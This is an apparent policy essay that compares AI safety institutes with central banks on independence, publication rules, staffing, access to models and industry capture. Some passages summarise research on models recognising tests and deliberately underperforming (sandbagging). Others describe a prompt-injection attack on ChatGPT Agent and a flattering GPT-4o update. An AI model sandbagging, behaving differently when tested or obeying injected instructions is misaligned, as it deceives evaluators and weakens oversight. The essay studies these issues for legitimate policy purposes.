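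The opponents of repeal had a good case too. Grudnoff (2024), in the think tank submission *RBA Reform Bill*, called repeal an error because the power served an important function. The economist Steven Hamilton told the Senate inquiry that even an unused power could be a check in a national crisis or a serious dispute, according to the Parliament of Australia. The government eventually kept the power in a deal with the Greens, the party that had most wanted to keep it (InDaily, *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light*, 2024).

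### The Coyne affair

Canada adopted its rule after a dispute that showed what can happen without one. James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada from 1955, kept interest rates high to restrain inflation and reduce the country's reliance on foreign capital. Unemployment rose from 3.4 percent in 1956 to 7.2 percent in 1961. *A History of the Canadian Dollar*, a Bank of Canada publication, describes how Coyne's relations with Prime Minister John Diefenbaker's government broke down. The government wanted a more expansionary policy, and in late 1960, 29 economists signed a letter calling for Coyne's dismissal.

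The government had no legal power to direct the Bank, and it could not replace Coyne at will because he held office "during good behaviour". It raised the issue of his pension, which the Bank's board had increased, and on 30 May 1961 asked him to resign, but he refused. In June the government introduced a one-sentence bill declaring his post vacant. The Daily Beast's *James Coyne Rest in Peace* reports that Coyne replied that the finance minister had a representative at the board meeting that approved the pension.

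The House of Commons passed the bill on 7 July. A Senate committee then heard Coyne's testimony and found on 12 July that he had done nothing wrong. The full Senate agreed the next day, and Coyne resigned that afternoon. In his resignation statement, Coyne (1961) called the verdict a vindication and said he hoped it would deter governments from using such methods again.

Macfarlane (2008) sides with the government, arguing that Coyne's policies conflicted with the government's and that he had overstepped his role by engaging in politics. But even if the government was right about interest rates, it argued about his pension instead. Trump's allies did something similar in 2025 when they criticized Jerome Powell over building costs.

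Coyne's successor, Louis Rasminsky, published the terms on which he had taken the job. The Bank would run monetary policy day to day, but a government that disagreed could openly direct it, and a governor who could not accept the direction should resign. Parliament wrote the power of direction into law in 1967. This power gives a government that genuinely disagrees with the Bank an alternative to attacking the governor.

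### What AI institutes publish now

No AI safety institute publishes all its evaluations on a fixed timetable. In early 2024 the British institute said it would publish only a selection of its results. That May it published scores for five models under code names. The following winter it issued detailed reports with the American institute on an Anthropic model, 28 days after its release, and an OpenAI model, 13 days after its release. It also summarises trends across many models without always naming them, and it has released its testing software so that others can repeat some of its work.

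This is a good record for a body with no legal duty to publish anything. But without a count of completed evaluations, outsiders can't tell how many it has withheld. The same is true of CAISSI, especially since the halt in June 2026.

The EU relies more on confidential reports. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the riskiest models send the AI Office detailed safety reports, but have to publish summaries only where this helps reduce the risks. Private evaluators also face limits on what they can publish. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

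### Rules for an AI body

The most useful rule is to fix the publication date before testing starts, when nobody knows whether the results will be awkward. For an unreleased model, this could be the planned release date. If the company postpones the release, the institute could move its date once and announce the change. A public register would list every evaluation by number, with its start date and due date. It could leave out the developer's name until publication, so that rivals don't learn about a model early.

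A deadline alone does not ensure that results are published. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to report results within a year. Nicholas DeVito and co-authors found in 2020 that only 41 percent of the trials they checked had met the deadline, and that the regulator had never fined anyone for missing it. They could count the missing results because the trials were on a public register. An AI institute that misses a publication date should have to publish a letter explaining why, much as the governor of the Bank of England does when inflation is too far from its target.

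The institute should also publish its method before it starts testing, including the dangers it will test for, the tools it will give the model, the number of attempts and what will count as success. Nobody could then redefine success after seeing the score. The exact questions have to stay secret, because a developer can train a model on published questions and make it look more capable, or safer, than it is. ABC News compares AI testing with the US government's car crash tests, whose data regulators share with the public, but a car maker gains little from knowing the exact test in advance.

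The institute should deal with private persuasion by keeping a log of every conversation about an evaluation with a minister, an adviser or the developer. The log would name the people involved, state any change they asked for, and be published with the report. Thomas Drechsel had to search archives to count President Nixon's contacts with the Fed, decades later, when the information could no longer make a difference. Britain has a more open channel for monetary policy. A Treasury observer may attend the committee's meetings and speak but not vote, as the Bank of England explained when the 1998 Act was new. The log would miss any conversation that nobody reports, so the law should make hiding one a disciplinary offence.

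Sometimes a government will have a good reason to withhold a result. The rule for this could combine Canada's immediate publication, Australia's statements from both sides and Britain's time limit. A named minister would sign an order identifying the type of result and the reason for withholding it, and the institute could publish a reply. The minister could not change the result, and the order would lapse after three months unless the legislature approved an extension.

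Finally, the director needs the right to report to the legislature without a minister's permission. Coyne cleared his name because a Senate committee agreed to hear him. Kohn considers legislators the most important audience for any central bank that wants to stay independent. US law already lets the Fed and several financial regulators send testimony to Congress without White House approval. The director could report secret findings to a committee whose members have security clearance.

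An institute without a statute could adopt the calendar, the published methods and the log immediately if its ministers did not object. The limits on withholding and the right to testify need legislation because they bind the ministers.

### Trade secrets, attackers and classified findings

Developers have a legitimate interest in keeping some facts private, such as how they built a model, but a poor score is not a trade secret just because it may hurt sales. The developer and the institute should agree on a list of secrets before testing. Once the institute has drafted its report, the developer would have a few days to point out errors and any listed secrets, and the institute would decide what to remove.

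Publishing is harder when findings could help attackers. The institute can usually report what a model did without explaining how to make it do that. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2025 it also began announcing within about a week that it had found a flaw, naming the product and the deadline but nothing that would help a hacker. This approach works less well for open-weight AI models, because a developer can't recall files that people have already downloaded. For these models the institute might have to keep some details secret indefinitely.

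Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose three levels of disclosure in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The public would see unclassified ratings, the developer would receive confidential findings about its own model, and details of the most dangerous capabilities would be classified. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. All three want an evaluation body to set these levels from its first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. They would also have a small group with security clearance use government intelligence to improve the tests, without letting the government write them.

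The levels make sense, but much depends on who assigns findings to them. If a security agency decides alone, it could classify a result because it is embarrassing. American rules have long forbidden this, but the officials who classify documents are usually the ones who apply those rules. The law could make every overall score public by default and require the minister to publish an order to move a score to a more restricted level.

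Canada has a similar rule for its central bank. When the Bank of Canada uses certain emergency powers to support financial markets, it may delay the public notice until the governor thinks publication will not make the emergency worse. An AI law should also set a deadline for publication, because the Canadian rule leaves the timing to the governor's judgment.

### One evaluation from intake to release

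Suppose a developer gives the institute access to a model today and plans to release it in 30 days. The table shows how the rules would apply.

| Day | What happens | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer provides access and lists its trade secrets | Nothing yet |
| 1 | The institute registers evaluation 14 | Its number and due date, day 30 |
| 2 | The institute fixes its method | The method, without the questions |
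| 3–16 | Staff run the tests | Nothing new |
| 17 | The developer receives the draft | Nothing new |
| 22 | The developer's time for comments ends | Nothing new |
| 23–25 | Staff test the developer's repairs | Nothing new |
| 26 | The minister signs an order withholding one score | The order and the institute's reply |
| 30 | The developer releases the model | The report and the log of contacts |
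| 116 | The order lapses | The missing score |

In the first round, the model completes a whole practice cyberattack in 9 of 40 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 percent, and the report will give that range. During one attempt, the model also finds a previously unknown flaw in software that water companies use. The institute classifies the details and passes them to the government's cybersecurity agency, which tells the software's maker. The developer receives full records of how testers got past the model's safeguards.

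On day 20 the developer's head of policy calls the minister. The minister's adviser then calls the institute and asks it to describe the cyber result as "limited". The director refuses and records the call. The developer strengthens the safeguards, and in the second round the model completes the attack in 2 of 40 attempts. The report will include both results, because someone might steal the model or bypass the new safeguards.

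The cybersecurity agency asks to keep the first cyber score secret while water companies install the repair. The score is at the public level, so withholding it requires a signed order from the minister. The institute replies publicly that the score alone would not help an attacker. On day 30, readers see the second cyber score, the biological and chemical results, and a marked gap where the first cyber score belongs. The log shows that the adviser asked for softer wording six days before the minister signed the order. Legislators can immediately question the minister about the timing, and a committee with security clearance can see the missing score without waiting for day 116.

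## Finding experts and getting access to AI models

Evaluation 14 began when a developer gave the institute its model, and the institute had enough skilled staff to test it in two weeks. Real institutes can't count on having the access or the staff. A central bank has fewer such problems because universities train economists, another public body measures inflation, and the bank can change interest rates without any company's cooperation.

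### What central banks can rely on

| | Central bank | AI safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Universities train and employ many economists | Most people who have built frontier models work for the developers |
| Pay | Often sets its own scale | Usually follows civil service rules, with exceptions |
| Data | Prices, wages and employment figures are public | Developers hold unreleased models and most records of their use |
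| Measure of success | Inflation, which a separate statistical office calculates | No agreed measure, so institutes design their own tests |
| Main tool | The interest rate on accounts it runs itself | Tests, which usually need the developer's cooperation |

American universities award more than 1,000 doctorates in economics a year, and the Fed's board employs over 400 economists with doctorates. Many came straight from a university and have never worked for a commercial bank. Professors who know the same theories and data can check the Fed's reasoning, though they are less independent of it than they look. The economist Lawrence White calculated in 2005 that about three-quarters of the articles on monetary policy that US-based economists published in American journals were published by the Fed or had a co-author who worked there.

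The Federal Reserve Act lets the board set staff pay outside the civil service scale, and some senior staff have earned more than the chair, whose salary Congress fixes. Private finance pays even more, but a monetary economist's usual alternative is a university, and the Fed can match university pay.

Governments can corrupt inflation figures, as Argentina's did after it began interfering with its statistics office in 2007. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and estimated inflation at about 20 percent a year, more than twice the official rate. He didn't need permission because shops publish their prices. Outsiders can't check claims about an unreleased AI model this way.

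### Pay and staff at AI institutes

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026. According to its recruitment notice, *Expression of Interest*, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a civil service base salary and an allowance. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97 percent of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into a pension.

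The top salary on the ordinary US federal pay scale was $195,200 in Washington in 2025, according to the think tank IFP. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the federal cap in total compensation, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. Based on IFP's figure, those amounts are about $390,000 and at least $976,000. Thirty senior researchers at $976,000 each would cost about $29 million a year, nearly three times CAISI's budget.

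CAISI doesn't publish its headcount. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if the centre bought no computing. IFP's figure for the centre's 2026 funding is higher, at about $15 million, because it includes part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the administration's 2027 request would raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million, which is enough for about 80 people at IFP's rate.

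Besides low pay, experts face a lack of vacancies. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, listed six teams, none of which was hiring. CyberScoop reported that NIST as a whole has lost more than 700 positions since January 2025. CAISSI also employs only US citizens, which excludes many of the people who work on AI in California. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed no technical vacancies in November.

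Many of the people who can evaluate AI models come from the companies that develop them. The British institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI, while Adam Beaumont, an interim director, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Staff also leave to join developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves can bias an evaluator, but hiring from developers also brings in knowledge of how they train and test their models.

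Public institutes can offer researchers freedom that companies often can't. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many leading industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite drastically lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. In *Reflections on AISI*, a former Google DeepMind researcher recalls expecting to give up technical safety research to advise policymakers, but then doing research in several areas at the institute. The right to publish is therefore part of what an institute offers in place of higher pay. The US administration probably also made recruitment harder when it stopped its institute from publishing assessments in June 2026.

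### How an institute gets a model

Access usually starts with a voluntary agreement. In the first American agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised access to "major new models" before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and research on security (Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*).

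These agreements guarantee less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies still grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, and under non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't see what a developer has promised or whether it kept its word. In August 2026 the White House finalised another framework, for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but by September it had not published the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

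The time allowed for testing varies. The 30 days in the June 2026 executive order are a maximum. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days, compared with several months for earlier models. In a few days, testers can run an existing set of questions, but they may not have time to build a realistic practice attack or investigate a strange result.

Evaluators also need versions of models that don't refuse dangerous requests. A released model refuses many of them, so testing it reveals little about what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given the American and British institutes much deeper access than customers get. The British testers received versions of models without the usual refusals, along with internal details of the safeguards, and sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

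The American testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and found two security flaws. They combined these with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attack worked about half the time and could have let someone take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This account comes from OpenAI, which was describing its own good behaviour, but it shows how much testers can find when a developer cooperates.

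Agreements organised around public releases leave out models that a company uses only internally. A developer might use such a model for months to write code or do research, and an accident or theft could happen during that time. Nguyen and colleagues would extend safety institutes' access to these internal models.

Even parts of the same government can have unequal access to AI models. The US agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP.

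### Britain's loss of access in September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials feared that Washington would become the only place where governments reviewed frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

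Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads, had asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model (Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If that is right, the policy may also explain the Mythos 5.1 case, though neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed this.

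On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had reportedly lobbied for the change, said the next day that the institute would keep its early access. But he told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

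Secure tenure and a protected budget would not have helped the British institute, because a foreign government put the pressure on the developers. No foreign government can block a Bank of England interest rate change by making a request to an American company. The institute also needed a minister's help to regain access to the models. A body that depends on ministers to negotiate with developers has a reason to avoid embarrassing those ministers.

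### Why AI test results are easier to dispute

Economists argue about inflation figures too. In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin told the US Senate that the consumer price index overstated inflation by about 1.1 percentage points a year. But that dispute was about how to improve one well-known number. Nguyen and colleagues write that AI has no settled science of assessment, so an institute has to defend its choice of test as well as the result.

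Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, soon become too easy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020, and the best models had passed 90 percent by the end of 2024. Once most models score near the maximum, their scores no longer show which is better. An institute then has to write a harder test, and the new results can't be compared directly with the old ones.

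Scores also vary between runs, because a model can respond differently each time it attempts a task. If a model succeeds with probability p and testers give it n independent attempts, the standard error of the measured success rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many attempts. The definition of success can matter even more. A model that completes an attack in 10 percent of attempts has an 88 percent chance of completing it at least once in 20 attempts. One institute could report "10 percent" and another "succeeds if allowed 20 tries", and both would be right. The first figure suits a minister who wants the release to go ahead, but the second may be more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

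The tools that testers give a model also affect its score, and staff have to experiment to find the best setup. IFP adds that staff must read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

A test result may be out of date soon after publication, because the developer may change the model so that it no longer behaves as it did in the test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Inflation figures don't have this problem, since a new figure doesn't make last month's wrong.

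Some models can also recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from evaluations and some from ordinary use. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the evaluation about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 92 percent for people. This ability makes good behaviour during a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, although it doesn't prove that a model behaves differently when tested.

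A model might also deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. In another 2025 study, a team at the British institute trained some models to underperform, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. Briefly training the underperforming models on a correct answer restored their full performance, but this sometimes improved the honest models too. Testers who can only send questions through a company's servers may not be able to use this method, so limited access also makes their measurements less reliable.

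A government that wants to ignore a finding can therefore say that the test was too easy, the model has since changed, or the testers used the wrong tools, and it will sometimes be right. Voters can't judge such an argument as easily as a minister's claim that food hasn't become more expensive. The same uncertainty gives the institute's staff more room to choose a result that pleases the government or a developer.

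An evaluation body would be making a mistake if it hid the uncertainty in its results, because one refuted finding would discredit later ones. Nguyen and colleagues want such a body to describe its early results as provisional and to monitor models continuously instead of certifying them once. Having a second institute repeat the test would offer more protection against a hostile minister, particularly if that institute works for a different government. But both institutes need access to the same version of the model, and Britain briefly lost that access in September.

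### A legal right of access

Unlike its American and British counterparts, the European AI Office can compel access to AI models, but only when a company's documents are insufficient or when the office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. Article 92 of the EU AI Act covers access through the developer's servers or by other technical means, including source code, and lets the Commission use outside experts. The Commission must give reasons and a deadline for each request. This resembles an investigative power more than a right to test every model before release.

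Britain could make access for testers a condition of selling a frontier model there. The law would need to say how many days testers get, which versions they receive, and whether it covers internal models and later updates. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommended leaving technical details, such as access, to expert bodies because a statute would quickly become outdated. It also warned that the AI Safety Institute would lose the industry's trust if it became a regulator. Having another authority penalise companies that break the access rules could address much of that concern.

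A British law might lead developers to delay their British releases, and in September it would have left them caught between two governments. The United States has far more leverage over its own companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed up to 30 days of testing that would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

Until a legislature acts, an institute can at least publicly name every developer that refuses access or offers less than it agreed to. That would cost almost nothing, and customers could take the refusal into account. Nguyen and colleagues would also put a developer's multi-year funding and its promise of access in the same agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

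### Better pay, secondments and shared tools

Exemptions from civil service pay, such as the British allowance, can reduce the gap with industry but can't close it. IFP says NIST already has legal authority to pay senior specialists above the ordinary federal cap. The Federation of American Scientists would go further and set up a federally funded research centre outside the civil service. It cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has roughly 700 staff and about $130 million a year. However, recent centres have taken around 18 months to establish. A director who can set pay also needs a published pay scale, or a minister could use special allowances to reward compliant staff.

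An institute can get experts more quickly through secondments, in which they work there temporarily while remaining employed elsewhere. American law allows secondments from universities and some other outside bodies, and the British institute also accepts them. They suit specialists in biology or cybersecurity whom an institute needs for a single project. A secondee from a developer should not test that developer's models or see its rivals' secrets, which rules out much of the work they would be most useful for.

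Shared test infrastructure would let a small institute do more. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers pay for common testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest, such as the non-profit research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations. Results from different evaluators would be easier to compare. However, a mistake in the tools would affect everyone who uses them, and developers could learn to do well on the shared tests. Institutes should share the software but keep some of their own test questions private.

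In the longer run, evaluation needs to become a career, as central bank economics already is. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in return for public service, stable posts, and conflict-of-interest rules that discourage people from using an institute as a route to a job with a developer. Even if a government offered the first scholarships in 2027, the students would not be experienced evaluators until the early 2030s. Jade Leung said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with governments. For the next few years, an institute will have to rely mainly on better pay, secondments, and people who have worked for the companies it tests.

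## Keeping the AI industry from controlling its evaluators

An evaluator who used to work for a frontier developer, or hopes to, may go easy on it even without political pressure. Long terms, a guaranteed budget and a right to publish protect an AI safety institute from politicians, but not from companies. They may even make industry influence harder to correct, because ministers sometimes push a complacent body to be tougher on an industry, and an independent body can ignore them.

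Central banks already face this problem with the financial industry. In *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, Adolph argues that legal independence gives central bankers more power to act on their own preferences, so it matters more who influences those preferences. He calls the financial firms and government departments that might later employ central bankers "shadow principals" and reports that, across countries, these principals had more influence where central banks were more independent.

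Independence still gives some protection against industry, since companies often exert influence through politicians. If a minister can't order an institute to soften a report, a company that wants it softened has less to gain from lobbying the minister.

### How capture works

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the regulated industry because a few companies have much more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a weak rule saves five AI developers $1 billion each and costs 100 million households $60 each. The public loses $6 billion and the companies gain only $5 billion, but each company will hire lobbyists, while households won't put much effort into fighting over $60.

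Companies can gain control of an evaluator in four main ways.

| Route | How it works | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The evaluator depends on payments that a company can withhold or renegotiate | Who sets the payment, and whether a bad result can reduce it |
| Jobs | Staff come from the companies or hope to join them | Where staff worked before and where they go next |
| Information | A company decides what the evaluator sees | The access the evaluator asked for, compared with what it got |
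| Shared outlook | Staff adopt the industry's view of which risks matter | Whether anyone from outside the industry reviews the choice of tests |

A shared outlook is the hardest of these to detect. The law professor James Kwak calls it cultural capture. Officials come to think like the people they talk to every day, even without a bribe or job offer.

### Central bankers' careers

In *Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics*, Adolph (2013) used career data from dozens of central banks and found that boards with more former financiers delivered lower inflation, which former financiers tend to prefer. In countries with weak unions, such as the United States and Britain, these boards also delivered higher unemployment. Boards with more veterans of other public agencies tended to do the opposite.

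*Bankers, Bureaucrats, and Central Bank Politics* offers two explanations. Working in finance teaches people to care more about inflation, and central bankers who want another job in finance have a reason to please employers there. The second explanation is plausible because the book also shows that the sector central bankers worked in earlier strongly predicts where they go afterwards.

Mishra and Reshef (2019), in *How Do Central Bank Governors Matter?*, collected the CVs of central bank governors around the world from 1970 to 2011. Over an average term of 5.6 years, a governor who had worked in finance was associated with three times as much financial deregulation as one who had not. The governor may not have caused the difference, since a government that already plans to deregulate will probably choose someone who agrees.

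AI evaluators' careers could bias them toward being too lenient or too strict. Those who used to work for a developer may have learned to accept its level of risk, or may have left because they thought it was too high.

### Examiners inside the banks

In 2009, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to study the risks that the New York Fed's supervisors had missed before the financial crisis (Beim 2014). Beim's team interviewed supervisors and found that many had deferred too much to the banks they examined.

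Some Fed supervisors had offices inside the major banks, but they did not take the initiative to act on what they saw, and the Fed's culture did not encourage them to, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Some interviewees blamed a lack of seniority and training. Examiners also said it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their own managers gave them too little support.

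The report relies on people at a single institution explaining a failure after it happened, so it can't show how much of the crisis better supervision would have prevented. But it is a useful warning about embedding evaluators in AI companies, which is a popular idea. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan 2026). These "embedded evaluators" would see things that a tester working through the company's servers never could, but they would also socialize with the people they were evaluating, which could make them less willing to criticize. An institute that embeds its staff should move them to another company every year or two, and should have a manager outside the building who takes the developer's complaints and backs the evaluator.

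### Officials who leave for industry

Economists disagree about how the prospect of an industry job affects regulators. It could make them lenient, because they want to please a future employer, or strict, because a bank that wants help with complicated rules will hire someone who knows how to enforce them.

The best evidence of leniency comes from salaries. US limits on what former officials may do apply only to people whose base salary was above a threshold. Using payroll data on 22 million federal employees, *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found an unusually large number earning just below it. This suggests that some had turned down higher pay to avoid the limits. The effect was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers. The paper also estimated that removing all such limits would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient and save companies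 about $340 million a year in compliance costs, according to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*.

Other studies find the opposite. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tracked the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private firms when enforcement was strict, which fits the idea that banks were paying for expertise. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who moved between the public and private sectors oversaw more rules and took more enforcement actions than those who did not.

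Banks can also become safer when they hire former regulators. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) found that financial firms' risk fell in the quarter after they hired a former regulator and that the firms did more to manage risk, especially if the new executive had directly monitored it at financial firms. AI developers might become more careful if they hired people who had spent years breaking through models' safeguards.

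These findings are compatible, because officials can be strict with an industry in general and still do a favour for the company they hope to join. They can also make rules needlessly complicated, which counts as more regulation in a study and makes them more valuable to future employers. An AI evaluator could do the same by designing tests that only a former evaluator understands.

### Rating agencies and the companies that pay them

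Nguyen and colleagues consider credit ratings the closest parallel to AI companies paying for their own evaluations. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

Credit rating agencies used to charge investors rather than bond issuers. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's waited until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bonds that both agencies had rated. Moody's gave higher ratings on average while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. Once Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

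John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 packages of debt from the years before the crisis. A rating agency's own model estimated how much of each package deserved the top rating, and the agency often raised that share. Packages that got larger increases were later downgraded more severely.

In 2003, however, Fed economists Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison found no sign that rating agencies delayed downgrading the issuers that mattered most to their income. They concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputation. The results likely differ because thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so an agency loses little business by offending any one of them. A small number of Wall Street banks arranged most of the mortgage packages, and each could take years of business to another agency. The market for AI evaluations would be more like the market for rating mortgage packages.

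### Fees from drug companies

Drug companies' fees now cover roughly two-thirds of what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) spends on reviewing and monitoring medicines. By the simplest comparison, the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons changed little after the fees began in 1992, although critics had expected the fees to make the agency approve more unsafe drugs. Congress's audit office reported in 2002 that companies had withdrawn six of the 193 drugs approved in the eight years to 1992 (3.1 percent) and nine of the 259 approved in the next eight years (3.5 percent), a difference that could easily be chance.

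The review deadlines that the FDA accepts in return for the fees are more worrying. Daniel Carpenter and co-authors found in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of their data. In the same year, Tomas Philipson and co-authors estimated that faster approvals had saved patients at least 140,000 years of life, while patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs.

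Drug-review fees may well have done more good than harm, because sick people gain when a useful drug arrives early. Delaying an AI model by a month rarely causes deaths in the same way. A legislature that makes developers pay for an institute should therefore keep the money separate from any promise about speed, and let the institute say publicly when it ran out of time.

### Why AI evaluators are more exposed

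An American bank examiner who offends one bank can still find work at thousands of others, but an AI evaluator has perhaps five frontier developers to work for, and they pay several times what a government does. Bank examiners also have a legal right to see a bank's books, while most AI safety institutes see only the models that developers choose to show them.

Developers also influence the science of testing. They have the most computing power for experiments and most of the records of how people use their models, so an institute may have to learn about a new danger from the company that created it. This would give developers some control over what counts as a danger.

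Rivalry between developers helps protect an institute's independence. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, points out that each company wants its competitors scrutinised and that some company will gain from enforcing almost any rule. This rivalry is a good defence against favours for one developer, but it doesn't prevent tests that are too easy for all of them.

### What developers asked for in 2026

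Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight of AI in June 2026. Thomas reports that Google proposed an industry body supervised by the government, while OpenAI argued that CAISSI had the expertise to build on. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to ABC News.

In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Around the same time, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published a plan to slow down AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

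On 16 October Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

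Evaluators would register with the department, and the developers they evaluated could pay them as long as the amount did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said evaluators would therefore compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

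Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its published ideas written as legislation. He said the company would rewrite the part on state laws and wanted states to keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. He defended a role for the courts because the power to halt a model could be abused, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage thresholds came from California law and were probably due for review.

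Mowshowitz objected that a dangerous model has to be taken down before the legal argument begins, and that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information inside the company. Cimino's worry about abuse is also reasonable, given that the government had blocked Anthropic's models during a feud with the company, but it does not explain why evaluators should need no licence.

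*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed five principles for a law, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. As written, these principles are stricter than the October draft.

### Influence and capture

Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss define capture narrowly, as an industry repeatedly shifting regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By this definition, none of the events of 2026 proves that developers have captured an evaluator.

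OpenAI's request for more money for the federal centre shows the difference between influence and capture. OpenAI would benefit from a stronger centre if Congress then decided that state rules were unnecessary. But the head of the White House science office and a Republican congressman also thought the centre needed more money, and they were right. Anthropic's draft was an attempt at influence. It had no legal effect and drew public criticism within days of being leaked, but it would have been more dangerous if it had stayed secret.

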